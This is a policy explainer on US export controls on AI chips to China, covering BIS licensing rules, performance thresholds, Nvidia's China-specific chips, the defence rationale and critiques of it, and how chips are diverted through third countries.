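# US export controls on AI chips as defence strategy, and the effort to stop re-export to China

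## What are US export controls on AI chips, and how do they work?

US export controls on AI chips are federal rules that require companies to get government permission before supplying certain powerful processors to China and to some other destinations and buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Successive administrations have justified them mainly on defence grounds. BIS issued the first set on 7 October 2022 and has rewritten the rules several times since, most recently on 19 November 2026. It can do this without a vote in Congress because nearly all the detail is in the agency's own Export Administration Regulations rather than in statute.

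The chip rules limit which AI chips China can buy. Related provisions cover the memory that goes into those chips and the machines that make them, which limits China's ability to produce its own.

### What an AI chip does, and who makes it

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run AI models in data centres. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images for games. A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and training or running it mostly involves multiplying grids of numbers together. GPUs suit this work because they do thousands of multiplications at once, far more than an ordinary processor. In 2017 Nvidia, the dominant supplier, added specialised units called Tensor Cores to its GPUs. Each could multiply two four-by-four grids and add a third, which takes 64 multiply-and-add steps, in one tick of the chip's clock (Del Sozzo,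 Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*).

A chip's usefulness depends on its arithmetic speed, how fast it receives data from memory, and the speed of its links to other chips. The export rules refer to all three. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor, supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Fast links matter because chips that train a model together constantly exchange results. Nvidia's link technology is called NVLink.

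Training a leading AI model takes far more computing power than one chip can supply. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, has a theoretical peak of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a large training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, one H100 would take about 8,000 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. Finishing in three months would take about 32,000 H100s working together. The number of chips developers actually use varies widely with the size of the model and the skill of the engineers. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reportedly relied on a few thousand H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia altered for China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026) cites a report that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, may have had access to about 20,000 of the newer H200.

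No country makes such a chip from start to finish. Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD, both American, design the chips with software from other American firms such as Cadence. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates the chips for both companies, and SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea supply most of the high-bandwidth memory. The factories depend on machines from ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials and a few others in the United States. ASML is the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet tools that print the finest patterns. Companies such as Foxconn, Supermicro and Lenovo then build the finished chips into servers, which is how data centres normally buy them.

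China buys at almost every stage of this chain and wants to replace foreign suppliers at all of them. Huawei designs AI chips under the name Ascend, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is the country's leading contract chipmaker. The United States can restrict supply at several stages, but it needs its allies' help at some of them. In 2023 it persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to align part of their equipment controls with its own. However, the Congressional Research Service points out that neither country generally requires a second licence when a foreign buyer re-exports a controlled item. The United States does, and much of its control system depends on that requirement.

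### One chip, from Taiwan to Shenzhen

Many of the chips that BIS wants to keep out of China have never been in the United States. US law still applies to them because it covers re-exports and in-country transfers as well as exports. An export takes an item out of the United States. BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines a re-export as a shipment of an item "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations) from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes the user or the use of an item within one foreign country.

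A B200, a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, could reach China through Malaysia. TSMC fabricates the chip in Taiwan, and a server builder there installs it in a machine, which is flown to a data-centre company in Malaysia. Another Malaysian firm later buys the machine, and a broker ships it to Shenzhen.

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* says the agency has jurisdiction over anything physically in the United States and anything of US origin, wherever it is. It also covers foreign goods if controlled US parts make up more than a set share of their value, usually 10 or 25 per cent depending on the destination. A chip made in Taiwan with Korean memory might fall outside all of these categories, but it is covered by the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. The rule applies to a foreign-made item if it is the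 "direct product" of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where some essential piece of equipment, including testing equipment, is itself such a product.

The B200 qualifies on both counts, since Nvidia designed it with American technology and TSMC makes it on production lines that include American machines. The second branch is more powerful because hardly any advanced chip factory runs without American equipment. The rule can therefore apply to a chip that a Chinese company designs and orders from TSMC, with no American firm involved in the sale. BIS first used the rule in this way against Huawei in 2020 and extended it to advanced AI chips in October 2022.

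Its geographical scope has grown in steps. The 2022 version covered China, and in October 2023 BIS added several dozen other countries that it considers risky. The January 2025 text, part of BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, covers chips "destined to any location worldwide". BIS formally cancelled most of that rule in November 2026 but kept the worldwide scope. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster calls this a major development. The flight from Taiwan to Malaysia is therefore a re-export under US law.

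An item can be subject to US law without needing a licence. Until November 2026, BIS enforced no general licence requirement for AI chips going to Malaysia, so a shipment could go ahead unless the buyer had a Chinese parent or some other restriction applied. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers chips sent there to be at higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with a head office or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the shipper meets certain reporting requirements.

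The data-centre company's sale of its server to the second Malaysian firm is an in-country transfer, which also requires a licence under the November rule, even if the server only moves across town. The final shipment, to Shenzhen, is a second re-export. Sending chips of this class to China has required a licence since October 2022, and BIS would almost certainly refuse one for a B200. The licence requirements follow the chip from owner to owner, so they apply even if neither the broker nor anyone else in the chain is American.

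A chip that passes through the United States is a simpler case, because shipping it from there to China is an ordinary export. The H200s that BIS has licensed for China since January 2026 go through the United States for testing by an outside laboratory.

Penalties for an unlicensed re-export can be large when the offender has assets within the US government's reach. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for 56 unlawful re-exports of chipmaking equipment, worth about $126 million, to SMIC through its South Korean subsidiary. The threat of such penalties is much weaker for a small trading company in Kuala Lumpur with no American business.

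### Licences, the Entity List and the headquarters rule

A company that needs a licence applies to BIS, and the Departments of Defense, State and Energy take part in the decision. BIS can attach conditions, for instance on who may use the chips and where. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy that the regulations set for the item and destination. Under a presumption of denial, BIS starts from refusal and the applicant has to overcome it. Under case-by-case review there is no such starting point, and officials weigh each application on its facts. (Some destinations enjoy the reverse, a presumption of approval, which BIS (2023) adopted for countries outside the arms-embargoed group when it widened the controls.)

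Until January 2026, BIS reviewed license applications to export advanced AI chips to China under a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to case-by-case review for the H200 and equivalent chips, after President Trump decided to allow their sale. The two policies differ less than their wording suggests, and much depends on the discretion of whoever is in office. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS clarified in 2023 that a presumption of denial still leaves room for approval, and that BIS has approved some sales to blacklisted companies under that policy.

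Two further mechanisms depend on who the buyer is. The older is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that BIS judges to be involved, or likely to become involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Anyone supplying a listed organisation with specified items needs a licence, often including for items that other buyers in the same country could get without one. Huawei has been on the list since 2019 and SMIC since 2020.

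Firms can get around a list of named companies by changing their names or setting up new companies. Huawei sold its phone business Honor to a consortium backed by the Chinese government in November 2020, and reportedly moved research teams and chip design capability with it. BIS never listed Honor. In September 2025 BIS tried to fix this problem with an affiliates rule, which would automatically apply the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed entities. Two months later it suspended the rule as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027.

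The headquarters rule, which BIS introduced in October 2023, requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to any company that has its head office, or its ultimate parent's, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China (including Hong Kong). Sending these chips to a Shenzhen company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore requires a licence, even if BIS has never identified the subsidiary. Some exporters were unsure what remained in force after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025. BIS (2026), in guidance dated 31 May, confirmed that the headquarters rule predates the AI Diffusion Rule and still applies.

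The rule concerns the supply of chips. A Chinese company that rented time on someone else's chips in Malaysia received no chips, and until November 2026 the regulations had no specific control on such rentals.

### Which chips are controlled: total processing performance

BIS needs a test for which chips are powerful enough to control. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation:

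TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to represent each number. The formula multiplies by it because a chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time. Otherwise, a manufacturer could double or halve a chip's score by quoting its speed at a different bit length. If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest counts. A multiply-and-add counts as two operations, and the figures leave out the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros in the data.

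Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The H100 performs about 989 trillion, so its TPP is 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800. In October 2022, BIS set the threshold at 4,800. The A100 exceeded it by 4 per cent, and the H100's TPP was more than three times the threshold.

The 2022 rule had a second condition: the control applied only if a chip could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. A chip that communicates slowly is less useful in a large cluster, but a company could escape the control completely by slowing the links and leaving the processor unchanged.

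In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed condition, so that a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls. It also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this measure, a manufacturer could cut the H100 design into four small chips, each with a TPP of around 3,950, and a buyer could put all four in a server and recover most of the original power. Performance density closes off this route because each small chip would have a quarter of the H100's TPP and a quarter of its area, which leaves the ratio unchanged. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19, and each small chip would have the same density.

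Del Sozzo and colleagues list the resulting thresholds. The strictest category covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second category covers less dense chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. A chip with a TPP under 1,600 falls outside both categories whatever its density, so a manufacturer could still avoid the thresholds by dividing the H100 into ten smaller chips, though the buyer would then have to buy and connect ten chips to replace each H100.

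### How Nvidia redesigned its chips

Nvidia adjusted its products to each version of the test. Weeks after the October 2022 rule, it had the A800 for China, and the H800 followed. Both kept essentially the same processor as the A100 and H100, but with the links between chips cut to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 also lost most of its 64-bit performance, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI. For about a year, Chinese companies could legally buy chips with the full arithmetic power for AI of the ones BIS had just restricted. Good engineers could partly overcome the slower links, and DeepSeek's did so by reorganising how their H800s shared the work.

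The October 2023 rule ended sales of both, and Nvidia announced three replacements within weeks. The most important was the H20, an H100 with much of its processor disabled. The table compares the main chips, using Nvidia's specifications and the formulas above.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | Controlled under 2022 thresholds? | Controlled under 2023 thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
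| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just within the rule's limits. Its TPP of 2,368 is 32 points below the 2,400 limit, and its density of 2.9 is just under the 3.2 limit. The other two replacements also fall outside the controls, the L20 with a density of about 3.1 and the L2 with a TPP of about 1,540.

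The H20's TPP is 15 per cent of the H100's, but the performance gap is much smaller for some work because the H20 has fast links and plenty of high-bandwidth memory. The 2023 thresholds counted neither. Memory speed often limits a chip when it is running a finished model, as opposed to training a new one. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) brought high-bandwidth memory sold by itself under control, but left memory already packaged with a processor, as in the H20, under the old chip thresholds. In April 2025 BIS required a licence for the H20 without rewriting the thresholds. It at first refused Nvidia's application, then reversed the refusal that summer.

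The pattern has continued with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In November 2025, BIS reportedly denied a licence for the B30, a scaled-down Blackwell chip. In September 2026, Nvidia released the RTX Pro 5500, a card for office workstations that uses ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM. The Congressional Research Service says the card may fall in a grey area of the current thresholds and use restrictions, and cites reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent may have ordered up to three million.

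Although Nvidia has designed chips that fall under each threshold, a fixed threshold leaves buyers further behind as the technology improves. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled about every 1.4 years. The 2023 limits hold unlicensed buyers below a level that the A100 passed in 2020, and by 2025 the best chip available in the United States, the B300, had 23.6 times the TPP of the H20. Licensing the H200 for China cut that ratio to about 3.5. These ratios compare the rated performance of single chips and leave out memory, the number of chips a buyer can get, smuggling and rented compute.

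### Timeline, October 2022 to December 2026

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS issues the first controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China. |
| October 2023 | BIS drops the link-speed test, adds performance density and the headquarters rule, and widens the list of countries. The chip rule takes effect on 17 November. |
| December 2024 | BIS restricts high-bandwidth memory and more equipment, and adds 140 entities to the Entity List. |
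| 15 January 2025 | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. In May 2025 it announces that it will not enforce it. |
| April 2025 | BIS requires a licence for the H20. |
| August 2025 | The Trump administration agrees to H20 sales in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds. |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review for China. |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access by Chinese firms, requires licences for five more countries and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. |
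| 23 November 2026 | BIS adds seven entities to the Entity List, several with ties to Alibaba or to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. |
| 2 December 2026 | The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, is still pending in Congress, as are bills to write the 2022 and 2023 chip rules into statute. |

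## Why does the United States treat AI chips as a matter of defence?

The US government restricts AI chips on defence grounds because they can train and run models for weapons design, intelligence work and cyberattacks. Most buyers, though, are companies that run commercial services such as search engines, chatbots and online shops. The full argument for the restrictions has six premises, which officials rarely set out in one place. A reasonable person could accept most of them and still reject the policy.

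### The argument and how to test it

1. *Advanced AI adds to military and intelligence power.* The best evidence would compare how forces perform with and without it, in exercises or in war. Records of Chinese military purchases show that the armed forces want AI, which is weaker evidence than a measured gain. It also matters which kind of AI produces the gain. Software that helps a drone recognise a vehicle can run on a small chip inside the drone, so its success would not show that an army needs data centres full of H100s.

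2. *Advanced AI needs compute in quantity.* Here one would look at how much models improve with more compute, and how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Suppose that amount halves every year. A developer stuck with a tenth of its rival's compute would then match any given model about 3.3 years later, because 2^3.3 is roughly 10. On those assumptions denial buys a delay, and its military value depends on what a country can do with 3.3 years.

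3. *The United States and its allies control the supply.* Market shares at each stage of chipmaking bear on this, as do the number and quality of the chips China makes for itself. So does agreement among the allies. In BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the October 2022 rule, the agency imposed the chip controls unilaterally and said it would replace them if a multilateral regime adopted its own.

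4. *In China, nobody outside can reliably separate a civilian buyer from a military one.* Inspections, procurement records and court cases can show how often chips sold to an apparently civilian company end up in military use. A few cases prove that it happens. To show that separation is unreliable in general, one would need something closer to a rate.

5. *The United States can make denial hold.* The test is how many chips Chinese developers obtain by smuggling or renting, compared with how many they would have bought in an open market. Denial does not have to be complete. If a fifth of the chips get through, the other four fifths do not.

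6. *The resulting advantage is worth its cost.* This is the hardest premise to test because it requires a comparison with a world that has no controls. One would want to know how far the controls have set back Chinese AI and the Chinese military, how much revenue American companies have lost, and how much faster China is building its own chip industry. Some supporters add that a lead buys time to make AI safe, a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

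Rejecting one premise of the argument can lead to a quite different policy. Someone who thinks officials can tell civilian buyers from military ones, but accepts the rest, should want a strict ban on sales to the Chinese armed forces and their suppliers, and fairly free trade with everyone else. Someone who doubts only the premise about smuggling has a reason to spend money on enforcement before writing more rules.

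### What officials have said

Three weeks before the first chip rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced a change in the purpose of export controls (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He said the United States had followed a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

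A sliding scale lets China buy better chips each year as American ones improve, so the gap between the chips China can buy and the best American chips stays about the same. The fixed total processing performance (TPP) thresholds of 2022 and 2023 let that gap widen.

Sullivan also cited the war in Ukraine. He said allied restrictions had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment, so export controls could be a "new strategic asset" for harming adversaries and even wearing down their forces. The example supports the idea that denying chips can hurt an army, but it is weak evidence about AI, because a missile's guidance system needs a few ordinary chips and an AI developer needs thousands of very advanced ones.

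BIS described the purpose of the October 2022 rule more narrowly. It said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to improve the speed and accuracy of military decisions, planning and logistics, and in autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It also listed the design and testing of nuclear weapons and of hypersonic and other advanced missiles. The rule was also meant to limit the surveillance of Chinese citizens, a human rights concern rather than a defence one. In BIS's press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), agency head Alan Estevez said his goal was to keep sensitive technologies with military applications from China's "military, intelligence, and security services."

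The 2022 rule gives little public evidence for these military uses. BIS described them as current but did not name a weapon or unit that depended on the newly controlled chips. It quoted a US intelligence assessment that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade, but that does not show what role AI chips play in China's plans. The chip thresholds also fit AI uses better than nuclear and missile simulations, because the simulations mostly use 64-bit arithmetic, while AI chips reach their TPP scores at shorter bit lengths. BIS wrote a separate restriction on supplying supercomputers to address the simulations.

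A year later, AI models featured more prominently in the official reasoning. BIS said in October 2023 that China wanted advanced chips for AI models that would help it overtake the United States and its allies militarily. The Biden administration's last major chip rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, put more emphasis on American leadership. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule's stated aim was to balance keeping that leadership with guarding against military, weapons and cyber misuse.

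The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 starts from economic and technological competition. CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a Washington think tank's annotated copy of the plan, reproduces its opening claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The race matters, according to the plan, because whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser, similarly said in the White House (2025) announcement that AI dominance would protect "our economic and national security."

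America's AI Action Plan would promote American AI to allies and partners while denying adversaries the most advanced chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The administration offered to export the full range of American AI technology, from hardware to standards, to countries that join its AI alliance. PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech* quotes the administration's warning that failing to meet foreign demand "would be an unforced error" because buyers would turn to America's rivals. To help keep advanced chips from adversaries, the plan calls for location verification in the chips so that the government could find out where they end up, according to Defense One (2025).

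In January 2026, BIS opened the way for H200 exports to China, citing "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority" and the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. Sullivan had used much the same goal to argue for tighter controls, so the goal does not by itself settle whether a particular chip should go to China.

BIS again cited military and intelligence threats to justify the November 2026 rule. It said that access to large amounts of compute could help Chinese organisations develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, spy on and disrupt computer networks, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. It called the restriction on rented compute a "logical extension" of the existing limits on buying chips. The rule uses "super intelligence" throughout because an executive order told agencies to use that term instead of "artificial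 intelligence". In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS also committed to promoting American technology abroad and disclosed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

### Why the controls cover the whole country

The United States restricts sales to civilian as well as military buyers, officially because of military-civil fusion, China's policy of putting civilian technology and companies to military use. BIS said in 2022 that the Chinese government spends heavily to remove the barriers that separate civilian research and business from the armed forces and defence industry. If a civilian company can pass on what it buys or learns, a ban that covers only military buyers is easy to get around.

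US controls on China had previously depended mainly on who the buyer was. In 2015 BIS put four Chinese organisations on the Entity List over supercomputers that it linked to nuclear explosive work. It added five more in 2019 over very fast supercomputers with military ties, and seven in April 2021 for supporting the armed forces or weapons programmes. Other Chinese companies could buy many of the same products freely. According to the Congressional Research Service, until 2020 BIS even waived licence requirements for certain dual-use exports to Chinese military firms if the items were for non-military purposes.

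Several restrictions applied only if an American knew that their work would contribute to a banned use, and exporters often lack that information. BIS argued that China's military-civil fusion weakened these restrictions because it made the eventual use harder to identify. A company could sell in good faith to a civilian customer and never learn how its product was used. In its 2022 rule, BIS therefore required Americans to get a licence to support the production of the most advanced chips in China, even when they could not determine what the chips were for.

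Inspections might have supplied the missing information, but they required the Chinese government's cooperation. Matthew Axelrod, then BIS's head of export enforcement, announced with the October 2022 rule that if a government's delays prevented an inspection within 60 days, BIS would put the company on its Unverified List, which names firms whose legitimacy it cannot confirm. After another 60 days, BIS could begin moving the company to the Entity List. This put pressure on Beijing to allow visits, but the Congressional Research Service reports that BIS still has trouble inspecting licensed users in China.

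Putting a buyer on the Entity List did not always stop sales to it. The United States added China's National University of Defense Technology, a military institution, to the list in 2015. In July 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty to charges over sales to the university between 2015 and 2021, and paid about $213 million in penalties. By the time prosecutors caught the sales, the university had had the software for years.

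A country-wide licence requirement makes the exporter's task much simpler, because the exporter only needs to know that the customer is in China. Suppose that three of 100 Chinese buyers would pass chips to the army, and that BIS has identified one of them. A list would block only that one, while a country-wide ban would block all three, along with 97 companies that would not have passed chips on. Whether the ban is worthwhile depends on the real proportions, how much damage the missed buyers could do, and how much harm comes from refusing the others. The 2022 rule contains no estimate of any of these.

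Senior US officials hailed the rule as a paradigm shift in export policy, according to the law firm Steptoe in *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China*. But BIS kept using the Entity List, and even in 2022 it reviewed some applications case by case, including those for chipmaking equipment going to American or allied companies' plants in China.

Officials have made a weaker and a stronger version of the fusion argument. BIS says it is difficult to tell which products will end up in military use. Sullivan went further in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, writing that China has "no meaningful separation between the military and civilian realms" and that civilian breakthroughs therefore flow directly into the security services and armed forces. If Sullivan is right, a Chinese customer's promise of civilian use gives little assurance. BIS's version allows licences with conditions, which the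 H200 policy depends on, since applicants have to certify that a sale breaks none of the restrictions on military users and uses.

The fusion policy alone does not settle which version is closer to the truth. Companies often carry out government policies half-heartedly, and a retailer may have little that an army wants. But the Chinese state has great power over companies in China, so a firm's lack of military business today is also weak evidence of what it would do under pressure.

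### Four aims, tested on one sale

Officials and supporters of the controls have at least four aims: to keep chips from the Chinese armed forces, to preserve a national lead in AI, to keep something China wants as leverage in negotiations, and to spread American technology. These aims are easy to confuse because all of them can be described as national security, but they can lead to different decisions in a concrete case.

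A Chinese e-commerce company might apply to buy 10,000 H200s for a data centre in China, saying it will use them to recommend products to shoppers. BIS has reportedly approved H200 sales to e-commerce companies including Alibaba and JD.com. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, with more and faster memory. Running at 40 per cent of their theoretical peak, 10,000 H200s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a little under ten months. The largest American data centres are much bigger than this.

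If the only aim is to keep chips from the armed forces, the United States could allow the sale with conditions. BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online retailers, from its November 2026 restriction on rented compute, saying they "do not pose the same national security threat." But the company could load different software and use the same chips to train a general AI model, or it might rent them to other customers, including a military laboratory. The January 2026 policy addresses some of this risk by requiring the company to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access, and the exporter to give BIS a list of remote users from China and several other countries. Officials who trust those checks could approve the sale, but anyone who agrees with Sullivan about Chinese companies would refuse it.

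Keeping the largest possible lead in AI would mean refusing the sale even if the retailer has no connection with the army, because every H200 it receives adds to the compute available in China, either directly or by freeing other chips for other work. BIS now applies a looser standard. A seller may ship China at most half as many of a given chip as it has shipped for use in the United States, so for this sale it must already have shipped at least 20,000 H200s to American users. The exporter must also show that the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. These conditions keep the United States ahead in supplies of the H200, and American companies can also buy the newer Blackwell chips. This approach somewhat resembles the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected in 2022.

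A sale can defeat one of these aims and barely affect the other. If a Chinese military laboratory bought 100 H200s, the controls would clearly have failed to keep chips from the armed forces, but the national balance of compute would hardly change. The 10,000 chips for the retailer could shift that balance a hundred times as much, even if the armed forces never used them.

A negotiator cares less about the retailer's plans than about what China offers in return. The administration might approve the sale as part of a trade deal, or hold it back until Beijing makes a concession. It has used other controls this way. The Congressional Research Service says the United States suspended the Entity List's affiliates rule in exchange for China suspending a new export control regime. That regime could have revealed much about the supply chains of American defence manufacturers, so the exchange also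 had a defence rationale.

However, a control is useful in a negotiation only if the government is willing to give it up, and an official who will trade it for a concession or a share of the proceeds has a harder time persuading allies that it is essential to their defence. Some former US officials have raised this concern, pointing out that previous administrations refused when China tried to negotiate over national security controls.

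The sale would serve the aim of spreading American technology, and a larger sale would serve it better. The retailer would pay an American company instead of Huawei, and its engineers would keep writing software for Nvidia's chips. Supporters of looser controls hope this will keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. Opponents reply that Beijing decides how long the dependence lasts, and that Chinese companies can buy Nvidia chips until domestic ones are good enough and then stop. The AI Action Plan does not settle this disagreement. Its export programme is for countries in an American alliance, and BusinessGhana's *Trump's AI Action Plan aims to block chip exports to China* quotes the plan's goal of "preventing our adversaries from free-riding on our innovation and investment." The argument for exporting to allies would have to be extended to cover a buyer in China.

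The rules in force do not follow any one of these aims consistently. BIS would consider the retailer's application for a data centre in Shenzhen case by case, but it keeps a presumption of denial for chips going to the same company's own data centre in Singapore. This would be odd if military access were the only concern, because the Chinese state has more direct power over a building in Shenzhen. Some disputes about the H200 that appear factual, such as how powerful the chip is, are partly about which aim should come first.

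### The containment objection

Critics say that a control on every buyer in China has become a way to hold back the Chinese economy rather than a weapons control. In an opinion piece for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, Lamb (2022) responded to Sullivan's plans for technological leadership and said that year's US security strategy showed a "Cold War mentality". Because the piece appeared in state media, it is good evidence of how Beijing wanted readers to see the policy, but not of what Washington intended.

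However, American lawyers with no obvious reason to side with Beijing have described the controls in similar terms. Covington's *U.S. Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022) called them part of a "new approach to technology containment." Four years later, Morrison Foerster described a long effort to limit the compute that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI models, for both military and civilian purposes. Official statements also support this view. In his September 2022 speech, Sullivan treated computing, biotechnology and clean energy as matters of national security, partly because they drive economic growth, and the AI Action Plan states economic dominance as a goal.

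The Biden administration's main reply was that the controls were narrow. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, Sullivan (2023) described them as tailored restrictions based on security concerns and rejected Beijing's charge of a technology blockade. The administration's slogan was "small yard and a high fence", which meant strict controls on a few technologies and ordinary trade in the rest. When Sullivan returned to the Brookings think tank the following year, his host recalled that the phrase had drawn both applause and criticism (Brookings, 2024).

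A member of Congress relayed a constituent's complaint that the October 2022 rule was too broad and would damage American companies, and that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied in 2023 that it shared the concern about unilateral controls putting American firms at a disadvantage, and that it meant the rules to be as focused as possible. It narrowed some provisions and widened others in the same document.

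The controls are narrow, but that answers only part of the objection. They leave most US trade with China alone, including trade in many less advanced chips, so they are far from a blockade of the whole economy. Within AI, though, they deliberately restrict civilian companies. The justification for this has to rest on military-civil fusion, or on the related point that a general-purpose AI model is useful to an army even if a civilian company trained it for other reasons. If a company publishes such a model as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it, the army can use it without obtaining any of the company's chips.

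That second argument needs a limit, because steel, electricity and a strong economy also help an army. A few of BIS's rules make sense if its concern is powerful AI in particular. Its exemption for recommender systems is hard to explain as economic containment, since those systems are commercially valuable to the Chinese companies that run them. The restriction on rented compute also applies only above a combined TPP of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster. That is about 760 H200s.

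The rule on buying chips has no such minimum. A Chinese hospital needs a licence to import a single H200, although one chip would take thousands of years to train a leading model. BIS could reasonably answer that a buyer can assemble a large cluster from many small purchases, and that it has no good way to track each chip inside China. In that case, the hospital is restricted because Washington cannot verify what other buyers do, which is a drawback of the policy even if no narrower rule would work.

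## How do controlled chips reach China through other countries?

A Chinese company that cannot get a licence for a B200 can try to buy one in a country where the sale is legal and have it shipped home. This is the most direct form of diversion, which means moving a controlled item to a buyer, place or use that BIS did not authorise. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports, citing the Commerce and Justice departments, that prosecutors under the current Trump administration have charged 17 people in six investigations over alleged chip smuggling worth billions of dollars. Chinese companies can also rent chips that stay abroad, which until recently was often legal, and some of the firms under suspicion also did this kind of business.

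### Why the trade runs through third countries

Nvidia sells most of its chips outside China, and until November 2026 most buyers in countries such as Malaysia needed no licence. Buying chips there to send to China was illegal, but the invoice looked the same as one for a legal purchase.

Trade figures give some hints of re-export through Singapore and Malaysia. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for 18 per cent of its revenue but shipped less than 2 per cent there. Nvidia says international companies use Singapore to handle invoices for goods going elsewhere. Some members of Congress were not satisfied and in 2025 criticised the company for failing to stop China from getting around the controls through such markets. The Congressional Research Service also notes that Malaysia's imports of Nvidia GPUs from Taiwan surged above 2024 levels in the first four months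 of 2025. Malaysia was building many real data centres at the time, so the surge is only weak evidence of smuggling.

The chips often pass through several owners. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes three sales channels: some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some buy from server builders, and the rest buy through a handful of large distributors. These distributors rarely deal with the final customer and instead supply a much larger number of small resellers around the world. According to the Congressional Research Service, resellers tend to hold far more stock than their current sales require, as insurance against shortages and price rises. A large order from a reseller is therefore not suspicious in itself, and Chinese buyers can try to obtain the extra stock.

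US law holds a seller responsible for a later diversion only if the seller had "knowledge" of it, which includes having good reason to know. Avellar and Grunewald explain that "red flags" in a transaction create a duty to ask questions, and that an exporter may not deliberately avoid information. If a newly founded company with no data centre orders 500 servers, for example, the seller has to find out where they are going. But if the buyer then provides a convincing lease and a list of customers, the seller may have done all that the law requires, even if both documents are false.

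The resellers are liable too. BIS can impose civil penalties on a foreign company without anyone's consent, but a criminal case usually depends on another government handing over the accused. The last reseller in the chain is the most likely to know that the chips are going to China, but is also the hardest to punish. Nvidia and the big server builders are easy to punish, but they often do not know where the chips are going.

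### What the prosecutions describe

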